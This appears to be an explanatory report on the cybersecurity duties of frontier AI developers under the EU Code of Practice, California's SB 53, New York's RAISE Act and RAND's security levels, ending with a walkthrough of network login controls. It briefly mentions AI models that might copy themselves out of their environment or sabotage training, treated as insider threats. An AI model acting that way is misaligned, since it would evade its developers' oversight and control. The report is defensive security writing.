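# Cybersecurity measures required of frontier AI developers

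## What the rules require and whom they bind

Frontier AI developers are companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. The best known are Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Governments increasingly expect them to protect those models, and the computers that hold them, from intruders, malicious employees and malware. For some years, governments relied mostly on the companies' own published promises. Legal requirements took effect in the European Union in August 2025 and in California in January 2026. New York and Illinois come next, while the United Kingdom relies on voluntary guidance. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, is by far the most detailed of these texts. Its Safety and Security chapter, here called the Code, ends with a list of security measures specific enough for an engineer to carry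 out and an outsider to check.

### What a thief would take, and how

Most of these rules chiefly protect a model's weights (the Code's word is "parameters"), which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has nearly the same definition. The weights are stored as ordinary files, and anyone who copies them has the model.

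When someone misuses a model through the developer's own service, the developer still controls the model and can filter inputs and outputs, restrict risky features to vetted customers, close the account or withdraw the model. Many of the safety mitigations that Samwald and colleagues give as examples depend on this control, so a stolen copy lacks them. If the model was trained to refuse dangerous requests, the stolen copy will refuse them too, but whoever holds the weights can train it further until it stops refusing. A thief still needs enough suitable chips to run the copy, which for the largest models is a real obstacle for amateurs but a small one for a state. Theft is permanent because the developer cannot monitor, correct or delete a copy on someone else's machines.

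Weights are created in a data centre, where large numbers of chips train the model and save its current state at intervals in files called checkpoints. The developer may own the building or rent capacity from a cloud company. Either way, staff manage the machines and storage through cloud accounts, which are administrative logins that usually work over the internet. Finished weights go to other data centres that run the model for customers. Researchers and engineers access these systems from laptops, in the office or at home, often through a single login service that also gives them access to their email and the company's source code.

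An attacker therefore rarely has to go near the data centre. A phishing email to one researcher can give the attacker a live login session on a laptop. That session opens a cloud account, and if the account has broad permissions, the attacker can use it to read the storage that holds the model checkpoints. An attacker can get in just as well through office Wi-Fi, an infected USB stick or an unpatched program, which is why a list of measures against the theft of AI models begins with basic items such as email filters and guest networks.

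### From Article 55 to Appendix 4

The European duty starts with Article 55(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk" (the Act's term for the most capable class) to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection for the model and its physical infrastructure. The article doesn't list specific measures, so it gives security teams little guidance on what counts as adequate.

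The Code sets out the details for its signatories, the developers that have agreed to follow it. In Commitment 6, they promise to protect their models and physical infrastructure well enough to keep the risks from unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft acceptable. Measure 6.1 requires them to define a Security Goal that specifies which attackers their security is meant to stop. Measure 6.2 requires them to implement appropriate mitigations to meet that goal, including those in Appendix 4.

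Appendix 4 contains 25 mitigation objectives, results that security must achieve, in five parts:

- Appendix 4.1 has four general objectives, on network access, social engineering (deceiving people into giving access or information), portable devices and software flaws.
- Appendix 4.2 has six on unreleased weights, from a register of every copy to encryption and the physical security of data centres.
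- Appendix 4.3 has four on the software and people that can reach the weights while the model is in use.
- Appendix 4.4 has four on insiders, a category that here includes models that might copy themselves out or sabotage training.
- Appendix 4.5 has seven on assurance: outside reviews, authorised test attacks, monitoring and a team that responds to alerts.

Each entry pairs an objective with a measure. In a typical entry, the third in Appendix 4.1, the objective is to reduce the risk of malware infection and of malicious use of portable devices. The measure, listed under point (a), is "policies regarding the use of removable media", such as USB sticks and external drives.

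Under Measure 6.2, a signatory must meet each security objective but may replace any measure listed under a point (a) with another that achieves the same objective, for example because of how its organisation or computer systems work. A developer that uses central management software to disable USB storage on every laptop hardly needs a policy on when staff may plug in a USB stick. In its Model Report, which informs the EU's AI Office of a model's risks and the measures against them, the signatory must justify how the substitute achieves the objective. The report also covers how far the signatory's security as a whole aligns with international standards or other guidance. Samwald and colleagues give the example of *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the research organisation RAND.

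It is less clear whether the listed measure is always sufficient. Appendix 4.1 requires signatories to implement mitigations "that achieve" the objectives, and under Measure 6.2 the appendix is only part of what a signatory must do to meet its Security Goal. On the more natural reading, a removable-media policy that nobody enforces fails both requirements. The duty also varies by objective. Signatories must *prevent* unauthorised network access, but they must *reduce* the risk from social engineering, portable devices and software flaws. A single successful phishing email therefore does not by itself breach the Code, while an intruder on the internal network is much harder to reconcile with the duty to prevent access.

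Signatories may introduce the security measures in stages as a model's capabilities grow, and several of the more expensive ones, such as hardware that keeps weights encrypted while in use, apply only "as appropriate". The Code's opening objectives state that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. It is still strong evidence, because the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

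### When the duty starts and stops

Commitment 6 of the Code covers a model's entire life, including development before release. Under the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI, that life starts with the main pre-training run, the first phase in which a model learns from a large body of data. A saved copy of a half-trained model is therefore covered, though security measures can be phased in, with lighter protection while the model's capabilities are limited.

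The duty ends when the developer makes the weights publicly available for download or securely deletes them. Retiring a model from service does not end it, so an old model on a forgotten backup drive still needs protection unless the exemption below applies.

*Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) gives three dates for the underlying legal obligations. They applied immediately to models released from August 2, 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. Models already on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

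### The exemption for models weaker than a free download

A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This is because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one they could download.

Only models with downloadable weights count for the exemption, so Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot launched on October 23, 2026, made no difference until its weights became public on November 4. Since then, a developer that sells access to a mid-range model but has never published the weights can compare it with K3.1 Pro. If K3.1 Pro is better at everything, the mid-range model is exempt, and its developer may drop the Appendix 4 measures for it without breaking the Code.

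Problems arise when a model is worse than another at most things but better at one. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) that Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse, which cut its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. If the mid-range model trailed K3.1 Pro in mathematics, coding and general knowledge but scored 85% on that hacking test, it would be worse on any average but better at something for which a criminal might well steal it.

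Commitment 6 has no test to settle the case. The Code is more explicit elsewhere. A signatory may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than an older one, and so skip some assessments, only if its scores on the relevant benchmarks are *all* lower than or equal to the older model's, allowing for measurement error. A developer that relied on an average to leave a superior hacking model unguarded would have a poor case, because the Code's recitals call for interpretation in light of its purpose, the control of systemic risks, and Appendix 1.4 lists offensive hacking among those risks. One could argue that the drafters deliberately left such wording out of Commitment 6 and that an overall comparison is enough, but this argument seems weaker.

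Commitment 6 leaves other points open on any reading. A model exactly as capable as K3.1 Pro is presumably not inferior to it, but benchmark scores are noisy and the commitment sets no margin. It is also unclear whether the comparison is with K3.1 Pro as Moonshot published it or with the most capable version outsiders can make by training it further, perhaps on the material Moonshot left out. The signatory makes the first judgement of whether its model is inferior, and would be wise to record the tests it used.

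The exemption also has limits. It applies to individual models, so a company with an exempt model and a frontier model on the same network still has to defend the network. It lapses if the developer makes the model more capable than its downloadable rival. It also appears only in the Code. Article 55(1)(d) of the Act contains no such exception, so a model that still counts as having systemic risk needs "adequate" protection, though the protection required may turn out to be modest.

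### California, New York and the United Kingdom

The American state laws take a different approach. SB 53 requires a "large frontier developer" to write, publish and comply with a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including its cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The law doesn't list security measures, so the developer sets its own standard, but it violates the law if it fails to follow that standard. The developer may omit details from the published version if disclosing them would harm its cybersecurity, but it must describe and justify the omissions as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years.

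New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now imposes almost the same requirements as California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 and amendments aligning it with California's law on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The clause on model weights in the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), matches California's word for word, but the sentence introducing it differs. California requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one, so a paragraph of general principles might satisfy California's law but not New York's. New York's law also applies only to models developed,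 deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it excludes academic research at accredited colleges and universities there.

| | Whom it covers | What they must secure | Kind of duty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and the Code | Providers of models with systemic risk | The model and its physical infrastructure | Adequate protection; for signatories, Appendix 4 or equivalents | August 2, 2025 |
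| California, SB 53 | Developers of a model above 10^26 operations, with revenue above $500 million | Unreleased weights | Publish own practices and follow them | January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California, for models with a link to New York | Unreleased weights | The same, "in detail" | January 1, 2027 |
| UK code | Any organisation that chooses to follow it | AI systems, their data and infrastructure | Voluntary | January 2025 |

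California's start date comes from the National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). Both state laws cover fewer threats than the Code. They mention modification and transfer of weights, while Commitment 6 also covers unauthorised access. The state laws therefore arguably don't cover an intruder who uses a model in place without copying or changing it, though the Code does. Neither legislature defined "unreleased". Both laws use a separate word, "deploy", for making a model available to others, so the sensible reading is that weights remain unreleased until the developer publishes them, even if millions use the model every day.

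Illinois has followed with its own law. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, that it takes effect on January 1, 2027, and that it requires yearly independent audits, which California and New York do not. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the duty to publish a framework, including protections for weights, begins on January 1, 2028. Both dates can be right if the Act takes effect before that duty begins.

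Federal law could still override all three state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported that, by late November 2026, the main attempts to override them were an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute. The FRONTIER Act, a bill pending in Congress, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, though one of its two sponsors now proposes to let stricter state laws stand. The bill could affect duties to publish security practices, which seem to count as risk transparency.

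The UK government published its voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. The code's 13 principles are meant for anyone who builds or runs AI systems, and they include identifying and protecting assets and securing infrastructure. It has no compute threshold and no special tier for frontier models. A developer that already meets Appendix 4 would probably find little new in the infrastructure principles. The code is mainly useful as a baseline for the many companies that the other rules don't cover.

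### Which models the thresholds catch

The EU, California and New York all identify the models they regulate by the amount of computation used in training. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The provider can contest this presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. California and New York define a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. Their count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. Because their definition depends on compute alone, a developer cannot seek an exemption for a model above the threshold, and regulators cannot designate one below it.

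On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and many had used far fewer, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan writes that some of these models advanced the frontier.

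If Anthropic counted operations as California's SB 53 does, most of its 2026 models are not frontier models under the law. SB 53 defines a model weight as a parameter *in a frontier model*, so the duty to describe and follow practices for securing weights does not cover the weights of those models. Anthropic itself is probably still a frontier developer, because a developer qualifies once it has trained, or begun to train, a single model above the threshold, and "most" suggests that some Claude models are above it. A developer could therefore be required to have a security framework for an older, larger model but not for a newer, more capable one, though in practice it would probably protect both in the same way.

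The EU's lower threshold covers many of these cases. A model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations is well below California's threshold but at four times the EU's. Whether the EU threshold covers the Claude models that used "far fewer" than 10^26 operations depends on figures that Anthropic has not published. A Claude model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations would come under Article 55 only if the Commission designated it.

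Training compute is a stand-in for capability, and Kaplan's figures show that another measure of training, pre-training loss, can be a poor one. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pre-training loss than its o3 (0.876 against 0.902, where lower is better) but scored lower on a capability index that Anthropic uses internally (137 against 149). The difference came from reinforcement learning. California's legislators foresaw that their definition might become outdated, so the state's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update it so that it still applies to models at the frontier. Kaplan's figures are an obvious reason to update it.

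### Who has signed, and what the others must show

Twenty-one companies appeared on the European Commission's list of signatories in September 2026. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and the French developer Mistral AI. The other fourteen are Aleph Alpha, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Bria AI, Almawave, Domyn, Fastweb, Pleias, LINAGORA, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, that chapter matters only to the few providers whose models pose systemic risk, and signing it is optional for the rest. Several of the smaller companies may never have had to apply Appendix 4.

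Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign the EU's AI code, as Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) noted, and none of the leading Chinese developers, such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, is on the list of signatories. Their absence matters mainly for the models they keep closed, since Commitment 6 would stop applying to any weights they published.

A developer that has not signed the Code owes the same protection under Article 55(1)(d) if it offers a model with systemic risk in the EU. Because it cannot rely on the Code to prove compliance, it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. The Commission's guidelines suggest a gap analysis comparing the developer's measures with the Code's and explaining the differences. They also warn that non-signatories may receive more requests for information.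 For security, the gap analysis resembles what a signatory does when it replaces a listed measure, except that the developer must do it for all 25 objectives, without the Commission's prior agreement that meeting them is enough.

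## Choosing the attackers to defend against

Measure 6.1 of the Code requires each signatory to set a Security Goal that covers outsiders who don't work for a state, company insiders and any other attackers the signatory expects. The goal must also reflect what the company's models can do now and will probably be able to do later, because a model that can help design a pathogen attracts different thieves from one that writes advertising copy.

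The measure lets the signatory decide how strong an attacker to defend against, but Commitment 6 still requires it to keep the risk from theft acceptable. If the signatory leaves foreign intelligence services out of its goal, it needs a reason to believe that they won't attempt a theft or that a theft would do little harm.

The appropriate measures then depend on the goal, as ALLAI explained in *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). A developer that plans only for criminals on the internet can rely heavily on prompt software updates and logins with hardware keys. Neither protects against a bribed engineer, who has a valid login and a key, so a goal that includes defending against insiders requires more, such as a second person's approval before anyone accesses the weights. ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers* lists four duties in the Code that deal with insiders: background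 checks, training in recognising insider threats, isolated environments that make it harder for a model to copy itself out, and checks for tampering with training data. If the goal includes defending against an intelligence service, the developer must also consider job applicants who work for that service and servers altered before delivery.

The goal also determines which attackers testers should imitate. A week of simulated phishing emails can't show that a developer would withstand a state's hackers.

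### Five classes of attacker

Developers and policy researchers mostly describe these attackers using terms from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which the Code cites. RAND sorts attacks by "operational capacity", from OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time and money behind a single operation. The last column below gives RAND's estimate of the chance that one attacker succeeds with one method, finding and exploiting a software flaw that nobody has yet reported (a zero-day).

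| Class | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget up to | Chance with a zero-day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist | 1, with some expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Up to 20% |
| OC2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | 20–40% |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate or insider | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | 60–80% |
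| OC4 | State-backed group or intelligence agency | 100, in several professions | A year | $10 million | Over 80% |
| OC5 | Top-priority operation of a leading state | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Over 80% |

OC3 includes insiders, although a disgruntled researcher has access rather than ten colleagues or $1 million. RAND grouped insiders with syndicates because a robust defence against either costs about the same, even though the measures only partly overlap.

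The classes describe operations, and the same state can run both OC4 and OC5 operations. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. A developer that says it can't stop "states" should therefore say which class of operation it means.

### How RAND scored the attacks

RAND (2024) identified 38 ways of getting at model weights, which it calls attack vectors, in nine categories:

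- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing logins
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing that system altogether
- attacks specific to AI, such as malicious code hidden in machine-learning software
- reaching protected data or networks by unusual means, such as wiretaps
- physical access
- supply chains
- human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion.

RAND listed an attack vector if it found a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought the vector likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that governments have kept secret.

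RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 from frontier AI companies and six from national security agencies. It asked them to score each vector's chance of success for each class of attacker, in equal steps from 1 (up to 20%) to 5 (more than 80%). An attack counted as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps remained. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and RAND estimated a rough centre of opinion without calculating an average.

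The scores are for an attack on an average technology company with basic security, so an attacker should do worse against a developer that has invested heavily in security. But each score covers only one attempt by one attacker. If ten unrelated groups each have a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89%.

RAND then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each sufficient to stop most attacks by the class with the same number. It introduced defences against each type of attack at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for it. Zero-days score 1 for OC1 and 2 for OC2, so defences against them start at SL2. Placing a spy among job candidates scores 1 for the first three classes, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5, so a developer that stops at SL3 has little reason to defend against it. RAND adjusted the resulting lists after further talks with the experts.

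The experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about strong ones, and more about hacking than about spies, break-ins and supply chains. The numbers for OC4 and OC5 are best read as informed guesses because much of the relevant evidence is secret.

### What each level costs

SL1 costs little, because modern cloud platforms and ordinary commercial products provide much of it. At SL2, staff use hardware keys, follow strict rules on remote work and keep weights on servers, never on laptops. Employees of any careful technology company already accept most of these restrictions.

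Security measures start to slow research at SL3. Researchers can work with the weights only through a restricted interface that makes copying difficult, sensitive actions need more than one person's approval, and fewer people have access. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how far to reduce access. Some insisted that a developer must cut the number of people to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. A good interface eases the conflict between security and research, because a researcher who can experiment on a model without being able to copy it doesn't need to be trusted as much.

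In RAND's judgement, SL4 requires significantly greater compromises on productivity. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, staff may not bring unauthorised devices into the office, and other departments can't overrule the security team. At SL5, all copies of the weights except those in production are kept on a network with no outside connection, and an engineer may not plug in a laptop to fix an urgent fault. RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible".

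RAND offered these lists as benchmarks and warned against treating them as a standard. Two later projects go further. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, turns SL3 into 262 controls adapted from NIST SP 800-53, the US government's main catalogue of security controls. The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible, and RAND thinks a developer can implement the controls within six to twelve months.

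*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) does the same for part of the top level. Their SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security staff from the leading developers, wants those developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The first version of the standard has 43 controls and covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

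Under the SL5 design by Thiergart and colleagues, systems with direct access to the weights would sit in isolated enclaves, each inside a single building, and any transfer above a set bandwidth would have to travel on encrypted drives. They concede that this might rule out training one model across several sites. Nobody could write and run code interactively inside an enclave, because every program would first need testing and a cryptographic signature. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* presents a design for SL5 facilities that serve customers and only run finished models. Its drawbacks include limited connectivity and software that operators can't readily change.

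The approach described so far protects files, but a developer may also want to protect its research methods, which can leak in a short conversation or through a glance at a screen. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same approach to these methods and identifies 44 attack vectors. A Security Goal should therefore specify the assets as well as the attackers.

### The goals developers have set

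Most leading developers state their security aims in voluntary safety policies, which predate the Code. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of these policies.

Anthropic has been the most explicit about whom it excludes. The "ASL-3" security standard in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) covered criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, most employees and state hackers who use broad, untargeted methods. It excluded states that target Anthropic specifically, a small number of private groups with state-level resources, and "sophisticated" insiders, meaning people who have standing access to systems that process the weights or can request it. RAND's SL3, by contrast, should stop a senior researcher from stealing the weights. A signatory would struggle to justify excluding these insiders from its Security Goal, because Measure 6.1 requires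 the goal to cover insiders and makes no exception for those with such access.

Anthropic's rewritten policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological weapons, or that could automate AI research, it recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" across the industry but doesn't commit to reaching that level alone. Its own plan for automated research includes "moonshot" projects on security against the best-resourced attackers. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company dropped its earlier promise to pause if it couldn't meet its requirements, but did not lower any existing protection.

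Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 shows how quickly the basis for such a goal can change. It disclosed a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic still rated the risks from automated research and new biological weapons as low. But rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading, found less conviction behind the first rating, because models had outgrown Anthropic's best tests, and substantial uncertainty behind the second. The report had no chapter or threshold for offensive hacking, which isn't one of the four threat models in Anthropic's policy. Yet according to rud.is, hacking drove more of the changes in the report than anything else, including changes to the appendix on weight security. The Code lists hacking as a systemic risk, so a signatory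 has to consider it when setting its goal, even if its voluntary policy doesn't cover it.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework bases its security aims on RAND's levels. It recommends SL2 for models that cross its first thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and hacking, SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that can fully automate it. SL2 doesn't cover crime syndicates or insiders, so it is a surprisingly low aim for a model that could help build a weapon of mass destruction. Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind describes some of these levels as recommendations for the industry, because one company's security does society less good if others don't match it.

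The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes kinds of security control for models with "High" capability, such as threat modelling and layered defences, without choosing a RAND level or listing attackers that OpenAI doesn't try to stop. An outsider can check whether a control exists, but the framework doesn't name an attacker to judge it against. For "Critical" capability, OpenAI committed to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. xAI's 2025 framework covers the choice of attackers much more briefly. It aims to stop theft by a motivated non-state actor, which implicitly excludes states.

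### Can a company stop a state by itself?

None of these four developers promises unconditionally to stop a state that specifically targets it. The most disputed question about security levels is whether any company could do so without government help. RAND's experts ranged from those who thought SL3 would hold against every attacker to those who thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND concluded that SL5 would probably require help from the national security community.

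Thiergart and colleagues see staff vetting as one of the main gaps. A company can interview applicants and their referees, but it lacks a government's powers and access to secret files. They leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough, and suggest that governments could help through classified contracts, information sharing or new legal powers. Sella Nevo, first author of RAND's 2024 study, goes further in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* and wants the United States to run a national programme to reach SL5.

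Anthropic justifies not committing alone by arguing, in the introduction to its 2026 policy, that if careful developers pause while others press on, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. That is a serious argument about slowing down, but a weaker one about theft. One developer's poor security makes another's pointless only if a thief can get an equally capable model from the weaker company. The Code exempts models inferior to a free download for much the same reason. A developer with an unreleased model ahead of the public frontier can't easily claim that thieves would find its equal elsewhere.

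The argument that developers need a government's help is also much stronger for OC5 than for OC4. RAND's SL4 benchmark is expensive and disruptive, and in 2024 one of its main parts, chips that keep weights encrypted during use, wasn't ready for production. But most of the benchmark consists of things a rich company can buy, build or forbid. A company may be unable to stop the most capable spy agencies' highest-priority operations, but that is a poor reason to plan only for criminals.

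Companies also cannot wait for governments before they start. Thiergart and colleagues note that security features in AI chips take years to develop, so a developer has to press its suppliers while they are still designing the chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that, on the present course, AI will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

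### Does AI turn amateurs into professionals?

RAND measured attackers by their people, time and money in 2024, when skilled labour was the scarce resource. AI systems now supply some of that labour. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware that AI had written. *Threat Intelligence Report* (Anthropic, 2026), which covers cases up to August 2026, concludes that attackers can work faster, attack more of a target's systems and use fewer resources.

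Nevo expects the trend to continue, with AI models giving more and more help to adversaries who have few resources of their own.

An amateur using an ordinary AI account to attack a frontier developer still faces obstacles. AI companies train their models to refuse to help with hacking, and the developer has a security team watching for intruders.

Models' refusals may not hold amateurs back for long, because anyone can retrain a downloaded model to stop refusing, and the best downloadable models are months behind the leading closed ones. A developer setting a security goal for the next two years should expect that, within that time, amateurs will have unrestricted models about as good at hacking as today's best.

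AI helps attackers more with digital attacks than with physical ones. It can find a zero-day or write a convincing email, but it can't give a hobbyist a wiretap on a telephone exchange or the nerve to break into a data centre. RAND's scores for hacking by OC1 and OC2 are therefore probably too low today, while its scores for physical attacks should need much less correction. Nobody yet knows exactly how large the correction should be, but a cautious developer would assume that one person with a few thousand dollars can attempt the digital attacks that RAND attributed only to syndicates. On that assumption, SL2 is no longer enough for a model worth stealing.

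Weak attackers sometimes need no such help. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, by attacksurfaceai, puts frontier developers at roughly SL3 and describes a reported breach in April 2026 in which unauthorised users reached Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's access.

### A worked example

Suppose that in January 2027 a signatory protects its current model at about SL2 and plans to start training a stronger one in March. Based on its earlier models, it expects an October checkpoint to cross its hacking threshold, which it defines as the ability to break into a hardened company network without help. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer and based mainly on the Code, could serve as a template for the document. The signatory could reason in the same order as Anthropic did in its report on ASL-3, starting with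 threat actors, then considering assets and attack vectors, and finally choosing measures.

Criminals would want this model for extortion and states for espionage, while any of several dozen engineers could copy it. The signatory might therefore write the following goal:

Once a checkpoint crosses our hacking threshold, our security should stop criminal groups of ten professionals with $1 million and any single insider, including one with access to the weights. By the end of 2028, it should also stop standard operations by state agencies. We do not expect to stop a leading state's top-priority operation.

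The last sentence needs a justification in the risk assessment. For hacking, the signatory can argue that a state able to assign 1,000 experts to stealing the model already has most of the hacking ability the model would give it. That argument would fail for a model that could automate AI research, because no state can do that yet.

The timetable is tight. If SL3 takes six to twelve months, work that starts in January ends between July 2027 and January 2028, and on the slower estimate the dangerous checkpoint arrives three months too early. The Code allows the signatory to phase measures in, so it can put first those that need to be in place first:

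- **By March 2027:** find every copy of existing weights, remove any from laptops, and require hardware keys for all access. Early checkpoints will be weak, so this is enough to begin training.
- **By September 2027:** move researchers to a restricted interface, require two people to approve any copy, start an insider programme, and hire outside testers to play both a criminal gang and a dishonest engineer.
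- **Ordered in January 2027 for use in 2028:** chips that keep weights encrypted during use, and data centre space where hardware limits how fast data can leave.

The signatory also needs a rule for what to do if a model nears the threshold before the security measures are ready. It could test a checkpoint every month and act when scores come within a set margin of the threshold. If that happened in July, it would pause the run, or move it to an isolated cluster that only a dozen people can reach, until the September measures were in place. It should write the rule into its framework in January, because by July a launch date and a good deal of money will depend on the decision. It should also revisit the goal whenever someone publishes the weights of a much better hacking model, since the criminals in the first sentence may then need fewer than ten professionals and less than $1 million.

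## Keeping unauthorised people and devices off the network

The first objective in Appendix 4.1 of the Code is to prevent unauthorised network access. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, from the European Commission, lists eight practices for achieving it: restrictions on sharing devices and accounts, multi-factor authentication (MFA), strong passwords, strong access management tools, 802.1X authentication, zero trust architecture, wireless networks protected to the same standard as wired ones, and guest networks kept separate from the work network.

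802.1X and the rules for wireless and guest networks determine which machines can connect to an office network. The other practices mostly govern logins, which matter more to a frontier developer because its staff reach its data centres over the internet.

### One login, from laptop to training cluster

Suppose an engineer arrives at the office and wants to restart a failed training job. At a developer that has adopted all eight practices, the login could go like this:

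1. When the IT department set up the laptop, a security chip inside it generated a private key that can't leave the chip. The company then signed a certificate for the matching public key. This device certificate lets the laptop prove that it belongs to the company.
2. The engineer plugs in a network cable. The switch at the other end blocks everything except authentication messages, which it passes to an authentication server. The server presents its own certificate, so the laptop can recognise an impostor, and the laptop signs part of the exchange with its private key. If the laptop's certificate is valid, the server tells the switch to open the port and which segment of the network to use. This exchange is 802.1X.
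3. The laptop can now reach the login page but not the cluster. The engineer enters a PIN and touches a hardware key, which signs a random challenge from the login service.
4. The engineer requests access to the cluster. A gateway holds the request while a policy service checks whether this person works on this training run, whether the laptop has current updates and whether anything about the request is unusual.
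5. If the request passes, the policy service issues a permission that lasts an hour and works only on that cluster. It lets the engineer restart jobs but not copy checkpoints.

At home, the engineer skips the 802.1X exchange and everything else works the same way.

If a visitor plugs in their own computer, the switch blocks it from the network. Someone who has phished an engineer's password still needs the hardware key, and stolen permissions expire within two hours. But malware already running on the engineer's laptop can wait for the engineer to log in and then use the same session.

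### Sockets, Wi-Fi and guests

802.1X works only with devices that can prove their identity. Many printers, cameras and door readers can't, so companies often admit them by their hardware address, which any laptop can copy. An intruder who unplugs a printer and copies its address can then join the network. Companies usually address this by confining such devices to a network segment where they can reach little beyond the systems they need, such as a print server.

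An ordinary network switch checks a device only when it connects, not each time it sends a message afterwards. An intruder can therefore put a small computer between an approved laptop and the network socket and send traffic through the port the laptop opened. Encrypting the cable link with a standard called MACsec prevents this.

Wi-Fi needs at least as much protection as the wired network because its signal reaches the street. In many offices everyone uses the same Wi-Fi password, which former employees still know. To meet the wired standard, each laptop must present its own certificate through 802.1X. The laptop must also check the server's certificate, or it may join an attacker's network that uses the same name.

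In 2024, the security company Volexity described how Russian hackers had broken into an organisation through its Wi-Fi, which required only a username and password. They had guessed employees' passwords but couldn't use them to log in to the organisation's internet services, which required MFA. The hackers were thousands of miles away, so they broke into another organisation near the target, took control of a computer with a wireless adapter and used it to join the target's Wi-Fi. They later got back in through the guest network, which the target had believed was isolated, because one system was reachable from both networks.

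A guest network should connect only to the internet. This keeps visitors' infected phones away from company machines, but the separation fails if even one server, printer or meeting-room screen connects to both networks. It also doesn't protect a work laptop that an employee connects to the guest network to get round a filter.

### Accounts, passwords and the tools that manage them

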